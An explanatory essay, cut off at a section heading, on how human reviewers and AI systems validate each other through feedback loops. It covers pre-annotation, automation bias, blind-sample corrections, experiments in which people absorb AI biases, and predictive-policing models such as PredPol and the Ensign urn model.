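# Human-AI feedback loops that validate themselves, and what independent checks add

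## How a person and an AI system come to check only each other

Organisations that use AI systems to sort documents, flag posts or read images usually have people review the results. Most also use the reviewed results to measure the system's accuracy and, later, to train its next version. The system's output is therefore part of the evidence used to assess it, and the reviewers may be relying on its answers. Agreement between the reviewers and the system can then rise while the answers get no better, or get worse.

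Suppose an insurance company wants to know which incoming emails contain a complaint. An AI system reads each email and suggests a label. An employee sees the email with the suggestion already filled in, and approves or changes it. The company stores the final label as the correct answer. At the end of the month, it reports the share of the AI's suggestions that match the stored labels as the AI's accuracy. It then trains a new version on the stored labels and uses it to suggest labels for the next month's emails.

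For example, a customer politely mentions in the fourth paragraph of an email that this is the third time they have asked. The AI suggests the label "no complaint", and an employee with two hundred emails left to review clicks approve. The monthly report then counts the suggestion as correct, and the next version of the AI learns that emails like this one are not complaints.

The company is invented, but the arrangement is common and is usually called pre-annotation. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes uses that range from training self-driving cars to detecting misinformation. Pre-annotation can cut weeks of labelling to days. The paper also describes the cycle this creates, in which reviewed labels train new systems that then influence later reviewers' decisions.

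### The basic terms

The email system is a feedback loop, meaning that its outputs influence its own later inputs. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews several types of feedback loop, including one in which a model's training or validation data depend on decisions that followed from its earlier predictions. In the paper's lending example, if a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, its later data may cover only the people it approved.

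Feedback loops aren't faults in themselves. Some are self-negating, as when a warning leads people to prevent the predicted event and then looks mistaken. Pagan (2023) found in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that a loop can reduce a bias as well as perpetuate or reinforce it.

The problem is self-validation, which means judging a system by evidence that the system produced or shaped. The insurer's accuracy report is an example, and so are some methods that involve no person, such as asking a model the same question several times and keeping the most frequent answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* that such methods measure a model's internal states, not whether the answer is true. If training has consistently instilled an error, every repeated answer will contain it.

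One reason a human reviewer can fail to break the feedback loop is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion with less scrutiny than it deserves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues note in the *International AI Safety Report* (2026) that people with this bias also discount information that contradicts the system. Randomised experiments have measured automation bias.

Ground truth is the fact that makes an answer right or wrong, whatever the system or its users say. Whether the customer was complaining is ground truth, while the stored label records what somebody clicked. Machine-learning researchers often blur the two by using "ground truth" for whatever reference labels they have, such as the majority vote of five hired annotators.

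A check is independent if the checker judges without seeing the system's answer, uses evidence the system did not shape, and does not share the system's errors or interests. An employee who clicks approve on the system's answer meets few of these conditions.

### Agreement and accuracy: a worked example

Suppose the AI labels 80% of the emails correctly. The reviewer, working alone, labels 90% correctly, and the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. But the reviewer is busy, so they accept 60% of the AI's suggestions without reading them and judge the other 40% alone.

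How often do the two agree when both work alone? Both are right on 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of emails. Both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%, and on a yes/no question two wrong answers are the same answer. That makes 74%. On the unread emails, agreement is 100% by construction. So:

- Measured accuracy of the AI: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.74 = 89.6%
- Accuracy of the final labels: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 84%

The company reports nearly 90% accuracy for a system that is right 80% of the time, and about one in six of the labels it records as correct is wrong.

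Suppose the reviewer relaxes because of the good report and starts accepting 90% of the labels unread. Measured accuracy rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.74 = 97.4%, but the accuracy of the final labels drops to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 81%.

| Suggestions accepted unread | AI's measured accuracy | Final labels correct | AI's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 90% | 80% |
| 60% | 89.6% | 84% | 80% |
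| 90% | 97.4% | 81% | 80% |
| 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% |

The AI is the same in every row. For every ten-point increase in the percentage of its outputs that the person accepts without reading, its measured accuracy rises by 2.6 points and the accuracy of the labels falls by one point.

The measure is also nearly useless for telling a good AI from a bad one. If the reviewer accepts 60% of the AI's decisions unread, an AI that decided every email by coin toss would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%. A perfect AI would score 96%, because the reviewer would still sometimes overrule it wrongly. The mediocre system scores higher than that, at 97.4%, when its reviewer is more tired.

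Hiring a second reviewer doesn't help if both reviewers accept most of the AI's suggestions unread. Two people who judge independently, each right 90% of the time, agree on 82% of items. If each accepts 90% of the AI's suggestions unread, they agree on about 95%. Agreement between annotators is a standard sign of quality in labelling work, but Beck and colleagues warn that it may overstate quality when all the annotators saw the same suggestion.

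The AI is then retrained on the stored labels. At 60% unread acceptance, 16% of these labels are wrong, and three quarters of the wrong ones are the AI's own mistakes, which the person approved. At 90% unread acceptance, that share rises to 18 in 19. Most of the errors in the new version's training data therefore come from the previous version. In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) describe how repeated updating can lead a model to predict its own outputs instead of the thing of interest, while its score on the recorded labels looks stable or even improves.

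Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, put a similar result in formal terms. They model a system that trains on data, makes predictions and mixes the predictions back into the data. They track the residuals, which are the gaps between each recorded value and the prediction. When users rely heavily on the predictions and follow them closely, the system enters what they call a positive feedback loop, in which the residuals shrink towards zero because the recorded data have come to match the model. Their experiments used two synthetic data sets, so the result shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does.

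Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) found a real gap like the one between the table's columns in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They asked paid annotators to tag 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines in New York, with five people tagging each excerpt, and used the majority vote as the reference. Some annotators worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by the language model GPT-4. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a system's tags that are right with the share of the right tags it found. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided annotators' tags and 0.79 against the tags of people who had seen its suggestions, though the excerpts and GPT-4's tags were the same. Llama, a model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

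The annotators in this experiment weren't clicking through without reading. Those who saw suggestions spent longer on each excerpt than those who didn't, partly because they had an extra question to answer, and they failed comprehension checks no more often. It is therefore probably too optimistic to assume, as the worked example does, that a reviewer who reads the email judges it independently of the suggestion.

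Tagging conversations is subjective and has no answer key, and some suggestions may have pointed people to themes they had missed. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of people and language models labelling text together, reports a few such cases. But even if every changed tag was an improvement, 0.79 would not measure how well GPT-4 matches people who tag independently.

### What a blind sample recovers

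The insurer can get around this problem with fairly little work by using a blind sample, which is a set of randomly chosen items that people judge without having seen the AI's answers. It draws some emails at random, hides the AI's suggestions and has the reviewer label the emails from scratch. In the example, the reviewer and the AI agree on 74% of them, however careless the daily routine has become.

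The raw 74% is a little unfair to the AI, since it counts the reviewer's mistakes against it. If the AI's true accuracy is θ, the reviewer agrees with 90% of its right answers and, by being wrong as well, with 10% of its wrong ones:

agreement = 0.9θ + 0.1(1 − θ) = 0.1 + 0.8θ

Turned round, this gives θ = (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 80%, which is the truth.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the general correction in 1978, for estimates from imperfect screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges, which are language models that grade a language model's output. If q₁ is the chance that the checker passes a correct answer, q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one, and p the share of answers it passes, then the estimated share of correct answers is θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). In the email example, q₀ and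 q₁ are both 0.9. A checker who passes everything reports 100% whatever the true share is. In that case q₁ = 1 and q₀ = 0, so the formula divides by zero, and no calculation can recover the true share from the checker's results.

With 400 blind items, the 74% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points from chance alone, and dividing by 0.8 widens it to about 5. The insurer would learn that its AI is right between about 75% and 85% of the time, which rules out both 89.6% and 97.4%. The margin depends on the sample size and hardly at all on how many emails come in.

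This calculation treats the reviewer's 90% accuracy as known, but usually somebody has to estimate it on items whose answers are certain. If the insurer had 100 such items that the AI got right and 100 that it got wrong, the formula of Lee and colleagues would widen the margin to about 8 points. The margin would grow much more, to about 24 points, if the reviewer were right only 60% of the time, even with the 60% known exactly, because the divisor would fall from 0.8 to 0.2. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability when a checker is barely better than chance.

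*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of wrong labels in collections of test photographs, includes both a correction for a checker's errors and a case where that correction breaks down. One person labelled images blind. On control images with known answers, this person never called a correct label wrong but missed 29% of the wrong ones, so the corrected share of wrong labels is higher than the raw share. A parallel estimate for one collection relied on AI judges, which had flagged only 1 of the 14 labels that the person found wrong. That estimate was 43%, with an interval from 16% to 70%, and the researchers instead reported the estimate based on the person's labels.

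Blind samples are already in use elsewhere. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), which examines how language models invent facts about their users, tested its AI judge on 400 of roughly 143,600 claims. The annotator could not see the judge's label, its reasoning, or which model had made the claim. In *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents and faulty tools, three people labelled each of 100 runs, and the software locked their labels before revealing the automatic verdict. The researchers also asked whether the annotators accepted the verdict after seeing it explained, but did not count those answers as independent evidence of accuracy. For hospitals, Adam and colleagues propose recording clinicians' opinions before showing them a prediction, for a random fraction of patients to avoid disrupting work.

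### Where the arithmetic can fail

The example assumes that the reviewer skips emails at random, but a good reviewer might skip the easy ones. At best, all of the AI's mistakes would be among the 40% of emails that the reviewer reads, and the final labels would be 96% correct instead of 84%. Selective reading is sensible when people know where a system is weak, though they can't learn that from a report that counts their own approvals as proof.

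The correction also assumes that the checker's error rates are the same for all items. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this limitation. Its researchers measured an AI judge's error rates on 164 pairs of review items and applied them to 65,704.

The most important assumption is that the AI's errors are independent of the reviewer's, which means the AI is also wrong on a fifth of the emails that the reviewer gets wrong. Suppose it is instead wrong on half of them, because both misread the same sort of politeness. Agreement in the blind sample then rises from 74% to 80%, and the corrected estimate of the AI's accuracy is 87.5%, although the AI is still right 80% of the time. If the AI shares all of the reviewer's mistakes, agreement reaches 90% and the corrected estimate is 100%. Hiding the AI's suggestion from the reviewer does not fix this problem. Only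 evidence that comes from neither of them can, such as asking the customer.

In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave the same short everyday problems to 142 people and 46 language models. Both groups did well when the soup was on the stove and Ali turned on the stove. Both had trouble when the soup was on the table, where the expected answer is that it gets colder. Across the categories of problem, human accuracy correlated at 0.89 with the scores of the best-matching model. Two stronger models, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, were clearly more accurate than the people and resembled them less. The overlap between people and models may well shrink as systems improve, but we can't assume that it is zero.

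A second AI is often a worse reviewer than a second person, because AI models tend to make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer and between models that are individually accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes grow more similar as capability rises. A more capable second model catches more errors overall, but it may still miss the ones the first model makes.

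### Four ways a check loses independence

- The checker sees the system's answer first. Survey researchers know this as dependent verification, and it pulls judgements towards the suggestion even when the checker is paying attention.
- The checker relies on data that the system shaped. A careful person with no view of the current suggestion will still go wrong if earlier suggestions decided which cases entered the records, or what the records contain.
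- The checker shares the system's training or its conversation. A model that learned from similar data tends to repeat the same mistakes, and a person or model that has followed the whole exchange starts from the same premises.
- The checker has a stake in the result, or depends on the developer for access. Bengio and colleagues note that developers hold information about their systems that outsiders lack, and that competition can penalise a company for delaying a release to test it further.

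## Experiments in which people and AI amplify each other's errors

In the insurance example, the reviewer labels 90% of emails correctly when working alone, and months of working beside the AI don't change that. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether working with an AI changes people's own judgement. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total. The main experiment builds a feedback loop in stages and measures the bias at each stage.

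### From a 3-point bias to an 11-point bias

Fifty people looked at sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. The researchers had made each face by blending a sad and a happy photograph of the same person, so they knew the right answers. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. This bias was small and already fading, with "more sad" answers falling from 57% in the first quarter of the session to about 52% afterwards.

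The researchers then trained a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples, on these 5,000 answers. On 300 new sets, half of them sad, the network answered "more sad" 65% of the time. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was 96% accurate and had almost no bias. So the bias came from the people's answers, and the network increased it from 3 percentage points to 15.

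It did so because the people's answers were noisy. Only 63% of them were correct, so they were a weak guide to which faces go with which answer. When the faces don't help much in predicting the answers, a network trained to match those answers does best by favouring the more common one. In the extreme case, the labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad". A network that also answered "sad" 53% of the time would match 0.53² + 0.47² = 50.2% of the labels, while one that always answered "sad" would match 53%. Glickman and Sharot trained a network on labels like these, and it called every set sad. When they instead took the correct labels and switched 3% of them to "sad", the network's bias stayed at 3 points. A slight bias in the stored labels therefore distorts the network's answers most on ambiguous items, where people's answers are least reliable.

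In the last stage, 50 new people first judged 150 sets alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more, and for each set they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could change their own. They changed about a third of the answers that differed from the network's. More importantly, the share of "more sad" among their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's answer to that set, rose from 50.7% in the first of six blocks to 61.4% in the last.

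These people had moved closer to the network, while the true share of sad sets was 50% throughout.

Overall accuracy wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The network was right on 66% of the sets, slightly more than the people it had learned from. But if a network is wrong on 34% of sets and labels sets "sad" 15 percentage points too often, nearly three quarters of its mistakes are happy sets that it called sad. For the first group of people, that share was only a little over half. Glickman and Sharot point out that it can be rational to learn from a source that seems better than oneself, and in this case the source was slightly better.

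The experiment ran the feedback loop only once. Nobody trained a second network on the last group's answers, so we don't know from this study whether the bias would have kept growing, levelled off or faded.

### Would other people have had the same effect?

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Another 50 participants studied 100 sets together with the first group's answers, then judged ten new sets alone. They answered "more sad" 54.8% of the time, about as often as the people they had learned from. When a further 50 people worked with these answers, their own judgements hardly changed.

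Two more groups of 50 were misled about their partner. One saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and the other saw people's answers but believed they came from an AI.

| Source of the answers | What participants believed | Own "more sad" answers, first to last block | Answers changed after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% to 61.4% | 33% |
| AI | A person | 50.5% to 55.3% | 17% |
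| People | AI | 49.0% to 54.6% | 32% |
| People | A person | No reliable change (average 51.5%) | 11% |

The label had a large effect on whether people changed their answers right after a disagreement. When they thought an AI had disagreed with them, they changed about a third of the disputed answers, regardless of the actual source. The slower drift in their own judgement depended on both the label and the source's answers, and it was greatest when a strongly biased source was labelled as AI.

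A second set of experiments showed that the same kind of learning can also make people more accurate. In these, 120 people estimated what percentage of 100 moving dots were travelling from left to right. They worked with three algorithms in turn: one was always right, one gave estimates about 25 points too high, and one made random errors. The biased algorithm raised people's own estimates by about 2 points, while the accurate one cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. In follow-ups where 50 people spent longer with a single algorithm, the bias grew to about 5 points and the reduction in error to 3.6 points.

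Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the measured effects were equally strong. So asking reviewers whether a system is swaying them is unlikely to reveal much.

The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, a program the public uses to make images from written descriptions. It produced White men in 85% of its pictures of a "financial manager". In the United States, 44% of financial managers are men of any race. Participants looked at six faces and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds. They picked the White man 32% of the time before and 38% after. A comparison group who saw abstract patterns instead went from 28% to 27%. The experiment shows that the pictures shifted people's choices toward White men. It can't measure a loss of accuracy,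 as the face experiment could, because no face in the test was the right answer.

### How often people adopt a wrong suggestion

The participants who changed a third of their disputed answers were sometimes right to do so. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of cancer samples, separates the good changes from the bad ones. Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumour, someone has to estimate, usually by eye, what percentage of the cells in the sample are tumour cells. In the study, 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, made this estimate for 20 images. Two weeks later they did it again with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

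On average, the AI helped. Without a time limit, people's estimates were 13.6 points from the truth when they worked alone and 11.7 points when they had the AI.

The researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one common DNA test requires. Experts switched to the AI's side of this threshold in 67 of their 560 AI-assisted assessments. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38, or about 7% of all the assessments. The switches therefore introduced more errors than they corrected, even though the average estimate improved. An estimate can become more accurate without crossing the threshold, for example by moving from 70% to 60% when the truth is 55%.

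The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right. But no group judged the images twice without the AI. Estimates like these vary a lot, so some experts would probably have changed a right answer to a wrong one on a second look anyway. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier studies from other medical fields that found rates of 6% to 11%.

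The experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The right-to-wrong reversals were equally common with and without it, at 19 each, though with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real difference in frequency. Time pressure does seem to have made the reversals worse. The resulting estimates were 27.8 points from the truth under the countdown and 19.4 without it, and people under time pressure gave the AI's number more weight.

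Whether people catch a mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 online workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. The researchers had written these figures themselves so that they could plant errors. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the definitions in the instructions, although those definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

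If the next system is trained on the checked labels, most of the typing errors will be gone from its training data, but most of the errors from misunderstood definitions will remain.

Beck and colleagues scored each participant on seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion. A participant who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%, and one who rejected every suggestion would have scored 57%. Participants got about two thirds right. Those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors and were less accurate than the sceptics. The researchers warn that AI researchers, who probably tend to view AI favourably, may overlook errors when they evaluate systems themselves.

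Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. This small amount of extra work made them more likely to accept whatever the AI proposed. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions, so the effect didn't show up in their overall accuracy, which was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). Every group saw suggestions, so it is unknown how many of these errors people would have made without any AI.

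### Checking a model that is usually right

Pathologists can judge a tumour sample for themselves, but many people who check AI output know less about the subject than the system does. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this situation in *Confirmation bias*. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour information that fits what one already believes. Participants answered questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, with help from a language model that was right on 75% of the questions. They knew the model was usually, but not always, right.

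In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but it would have been higher if they had copied the model's answers.

The second study gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions each, and could search the web for about 20 minutes per question after reading the model's answer. They finished at 73% to 74%, almost the same as the model's score. Their research had made them more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that because a wrong answer can contain many true statements, people may have gained confidence each time they confirmed one.

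Ten other people did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, and two scored lower than nearly all of them. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but if both groups are equally accurate, people who haven't seen the model's answers would be more useful as checkers because they reach their own answers independently.

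In an earlier, more encouraging study by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that study's data and found that, on general-knowledge questions, participants were less likely to be right when the conversation went beyond a single exchange. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. If so, the gain came from participants knowing things the model didn't, and it will shrink as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues tested models from 2023, and the gap between a lay reviewer and a current model is wider.

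### From the laboratory to the workplace

The percentages from these experiments can't serve as estimates for an office or a hospital. The researchers recruited most participants online and paid them for a short task in which mistakes harmed no one. The faces were on the screen for half a second, so people had little except the AI to base their judgments on. The biased dot algorithm was a fixed formula designed to make large errors, and even in the longer follow-up people picked up only about a fifth of its error. Glickman and Sharot also didn't test whether the bias lasts once the AI is gone.

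Real reviewers have some protection that the participants lacked, because they usually know the subject, have to answer for the result, and sometimes learn how a case turned out. In the pathology study, more experienced people relied less on the AI, although this could also mean they ignored some good advice. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. When the people were better than the AI, the combination beat both.

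Other features of real work probably make the problem worse. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn checking into routine acceptance, because questioning the system doesn't seem worth the effort. In Spatola's own experiments, tools that gave direct answers made people rely on them more over time, and people were then less able to notice even obvious errors when such a tool went wrong. Spatola applies these results to government offices without measurements from one, but a similar effect there is plausible and would be consistent with how the countdown affected the pathologists.

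The experiments were also brief, whereas a doctor may use the same system for years and lose some of the skill needed to check it. The face network gave the same answer regardless of who was using it, unlike a chatbot that tends to agree with its user.

The pathology study is the closest to real practice because it used trained staff, a working AI and a routine task. But participants did not see the clinical background that a pathologist would normally have, and no patient's care depended on their answers. The study supports the claim that experts sometimes give up a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion. How often they do so in a busy laboratory is still unknown.

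### Remedies that researchers have tried

Engineers have many technical methods for reducing bias in AI systems, but von Felten points out in *Beyond Isolation* (2025) that researchers have done much less work on methods for reducing bias in the people who use them.

Having people commit to an answer before they see the AI's is often suggested, but it didn't stop bias from growing in the face and dot experiments. Everyone answered first on every trial, and their bias still grew because they had learned from the AI's earlier answers. Answering first may well protect the current judgement, but these experiments didn't measure how much, since no group saw the AI's answer first.

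The result means that employees who have worked with the AI's suggestions for months may still label some emails the way the AI would, even when the insurer hides the suggestions. It is safer to give the blind sample to people who haven't used the system.

In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, half of the participants read an argument written by the model for each of the two possible answers before they conversed with it. Their final accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, too small a difference to rule out chance. Those who read the arguments did better on the questions that the model got wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance. The probabilities they gave were slightly less accurate overall. The arguments had weakened their trust in the model, and strong trust usually improves accuracy when a model is right three times out of four.

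In the second study, half of the freelancers also received a list of points to research, written by the model whose answer they were checking. The list did not help, and in the first wave of participants, those who had it did worse. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to be useful to a non-expert.

Paying people for accuracy didn't help much either. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their participants and found no meaningful effect, though they note that the sum may have been too small. Recchia and colleagues paid some of their freelancers $15 for every correct answer, but they still became more confident in the model's wrong answers. Laziness is therefore unlikely to explain most of the errors. Explanations from the AI don't always prevent errors either. The pathology system marked the cells it had detected and showed reference examples,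 and experts still followed some of its mistakes.

Beck and colleagues also propose, but haven't tested, splitting the job between two groups. One group would only judge whether each suggestion is right, and the other would supply the corrections, so that rejecting a suggestion never creates extra work for the person who rejects it.

The clearest success comes from experiments without AI. In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues showed people a mixture of green and blue dots and asked which colour was more common. They paid for correct answers, and some participants also earned a little for every dot of one colour, which tempted them to see more of it. Participants who worked alone chose their favoured colour 56.2% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who could see the judgements of an earlier group with the same bonus.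 Accuracy rose along with bias, from 60.8% to 64.6%, as it had in the face network.

Hardy and colleagues then changed which of the earlier judgements people saw. They estimated each person's bias and weighted each judgement by its probability in the whole population divided by its probability from that person. Suppose someone says "green" 60% of the time when the population says it 50% of the time. Each "green" from this person gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83, and each "blue" gets 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25, so six greens and four blues count as five of each. In two large experiments, showing people a sample drawn with these weights reduced the amplification and kept the benefits of sharing information.

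An organisation could try the same method on its stored labels before training an AI on them. It doesn't require anyone to work out the correct answers, but it can only correct people towards the average of the population. In the dot experiments, the colour each person favoured was random, so the two biases roughly cancelled out. But the people who judged the faces leaned towards "sad" as a group. Weighting their answers to match the group's average would have left the 3-point bias in place for the network to enlarge. Removing it would have required knowing how many of the sets were really sad.

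## Predictive policing that learns from the arrests it causes

Glickman and Sharot knew how many of their sets of faces were sad because they had made the sets themselves. Nobody has a comparable true count of crimes. Police records include the offences that residents report and the ones that officers come across, and what officers come across depends on where they go. If a police department uses software to forecast crime from these records and plan patrols, those patrols produce some of the records used in the next forecast. This was one of the first AI feedback loops that researchers analysed mathematically.

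### How PredPol turned past crimes into patrols

PredPol, short for "predictive policing", is software that academics in California developed and two of them founded a company to sell. Mohler, Short and colleagues describe the algorithm in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. It comes from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. The software divides a city into squares 150 metres wide, about the size of a city block, and estimates a crime rate for each:

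rate now = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the square, of θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

The first term, μ, is the square's background rate, which the software estimates from a year of records. Each past crime adds an amount that is largest right after the crime and fades at a speed set by ω. One crime sets off an average of θ further crimes. Early each morning the software updated these numbers and ranked the squares. The top 20 went onto a map, and officers visited them when they weren't answering calls.

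The algorithm used the type, place and time of past incidents and no data on race or income. But it could not distinguish a square with a lot of crime from one where police record a lot of crime.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish reported incidents, which residents bring to the police, for example by phone, from discovered incidents, which officers observe where the software sent them. Only discovered incidents feed directly into the loop. The mix depends on the offence, since police mostly learn of burglaries from victims and of drug possession by searching people.

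Reported incidents aren't a perfect measure of crime either. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, cites an analysis of 26 large American cities in which a 10% increase in officers per resident was associated with a 1.5% increase in the reporting rate for household thefts. Isaac also cites a study estimating that residents of minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude.

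### The Oakland simulation

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They chose drug crime because drug use can be estimated without police records. They combined results from a national health survey, which asks people whether they use drugs, with a synthetic population of the city to estimate how many users lived in each grid square.

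Estimated drug use was about equally common everywhere in Oakland, but the police records clustered in West Oakland and around the Fruitvale neighbourhood, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. An article from the American Mathematical Society quotes Lum and Isaac's figure that these clusters had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

The algorithm's choices followed the police records, and it would have sent police to Black residents' neighbourhoods at about twice the rate of white residents' neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac then added feedback by assuming a 20% chance each day that officers would find additional crime in a square they were sent to. With these discoveries in the data, the predicted odds of crime in the chosen squares rose further above the odds elsewhere.

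PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, objected in Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that the company did not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Others objected that people don't always take drugs at home. Lum answered both objections in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), where Lum worked. Lum explained that drug crime was the example because it allowed a comparison with the survey. The feedback result also doesn't depend on the survey, because even perfectly representative records would become unrepresentative once officers started finding extra crime wherever the software sent them.

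That reply seems right to me as logic, but it leaves the size of the effect open.

 The 20% was an assumption, and no officer patrolled Oakland on the strength of these predictions.

### One officer, two areas and an urn

Ensign and colleagues reduced the problem to one police officer and two areas, A and B. In their model, an urn holds red balls for A and black balls for B, which represent the crimes on record. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour.

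The model's assumptions are favorable to the police, since the officer finds crime at exactly the true rate in either area, with no prejudice and no false records.

Suppose first that both areas have the same crime rate. Over time, the share of red balls settles at a random value unrelated to crime. This value follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run share between 0% and 100% is equally likely.

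Starting with a longer crime history narrows the range of likely patrol shares, but that range can still exclude the correct share. Ensign and colleagues took their starting numbers from Oakland's records, with 609 incidents in the busiest area and 379 in the next. If the two areas had equal crime from then on, the correct share would be 50% each, but the first area would still end up with between about 59% and 65% of the patrols 95% of the time.

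The records can't correct this because they grow in proportion to the visits. An area with 62% of the balls gets 62% of the visits and, if crime rates are equal, about 62% of the new records. Anyone who checked the forecast against those records would conclude it was accurate.

Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. From an even start, B supplies 11/21 (52.4%) of the new records, which happens to be its correct share. But once B holds 52.4% of the balls, it gets 52.4% of the visits, and its share of new records rises to 54.8%, which brings more visits, and so on. Ensign and colleagues prove that the officer eventually goes only to B.

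Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in one area. If the urn starts evenly split and never loses a ball, the number of A's balls has to grow by a factor of roughly 9¹⁰, or 3.5 billion, before B gets 90% of the visits. Larger differences in crime and faster removal of old balls make this happen much sooner. In simulations with Oakland's estimated drug use, where each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing per round, nearly all patrols went to the busier area within 1,000 days.

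### Adding the crimes that residents report

Real systems also use reported incidents, which reach the police wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for A's long-run share of patrols, x, when both sorts of record go into the urn:

x = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ )

Here λ is A's correct share, and κ is the strength of the evidence from outside the loop relative to the loop's own effect. The numerator of κ is the weight on reported incidents times the sum of the two reporting rates, and its denominator is the weight on discovered incidents times the difference between the two discovery rates.

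With rates of 10% and 11%, λ is 10/21, or 47.6%. If each type of record gets half the weight, κ = (0.5 × 0.21) / (0.5 × 0.01) = 21, and x = 11 − √(121 − 10) = 46.4%, about 1.2 percentage points below λ. If reported incidents get 5% of the weight, κ falls to 1.105 and A's share falls to 29%.

| Weight on reported incidents | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 47.6% (correct) |
| 50% | 46.4% |
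| 20% | 43.0% |
| 5% | 29.0% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 0% | 0% |

So how much harm such a loop does depends heavily on the offence. Software that forecasts burglary from victims' reports would sit near the top of the table, and software that forecasts drug possession near the bottom. The table also assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate, so even the top row is wrong if people in A have stopped calling the police.

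### Discounting what the patrols find

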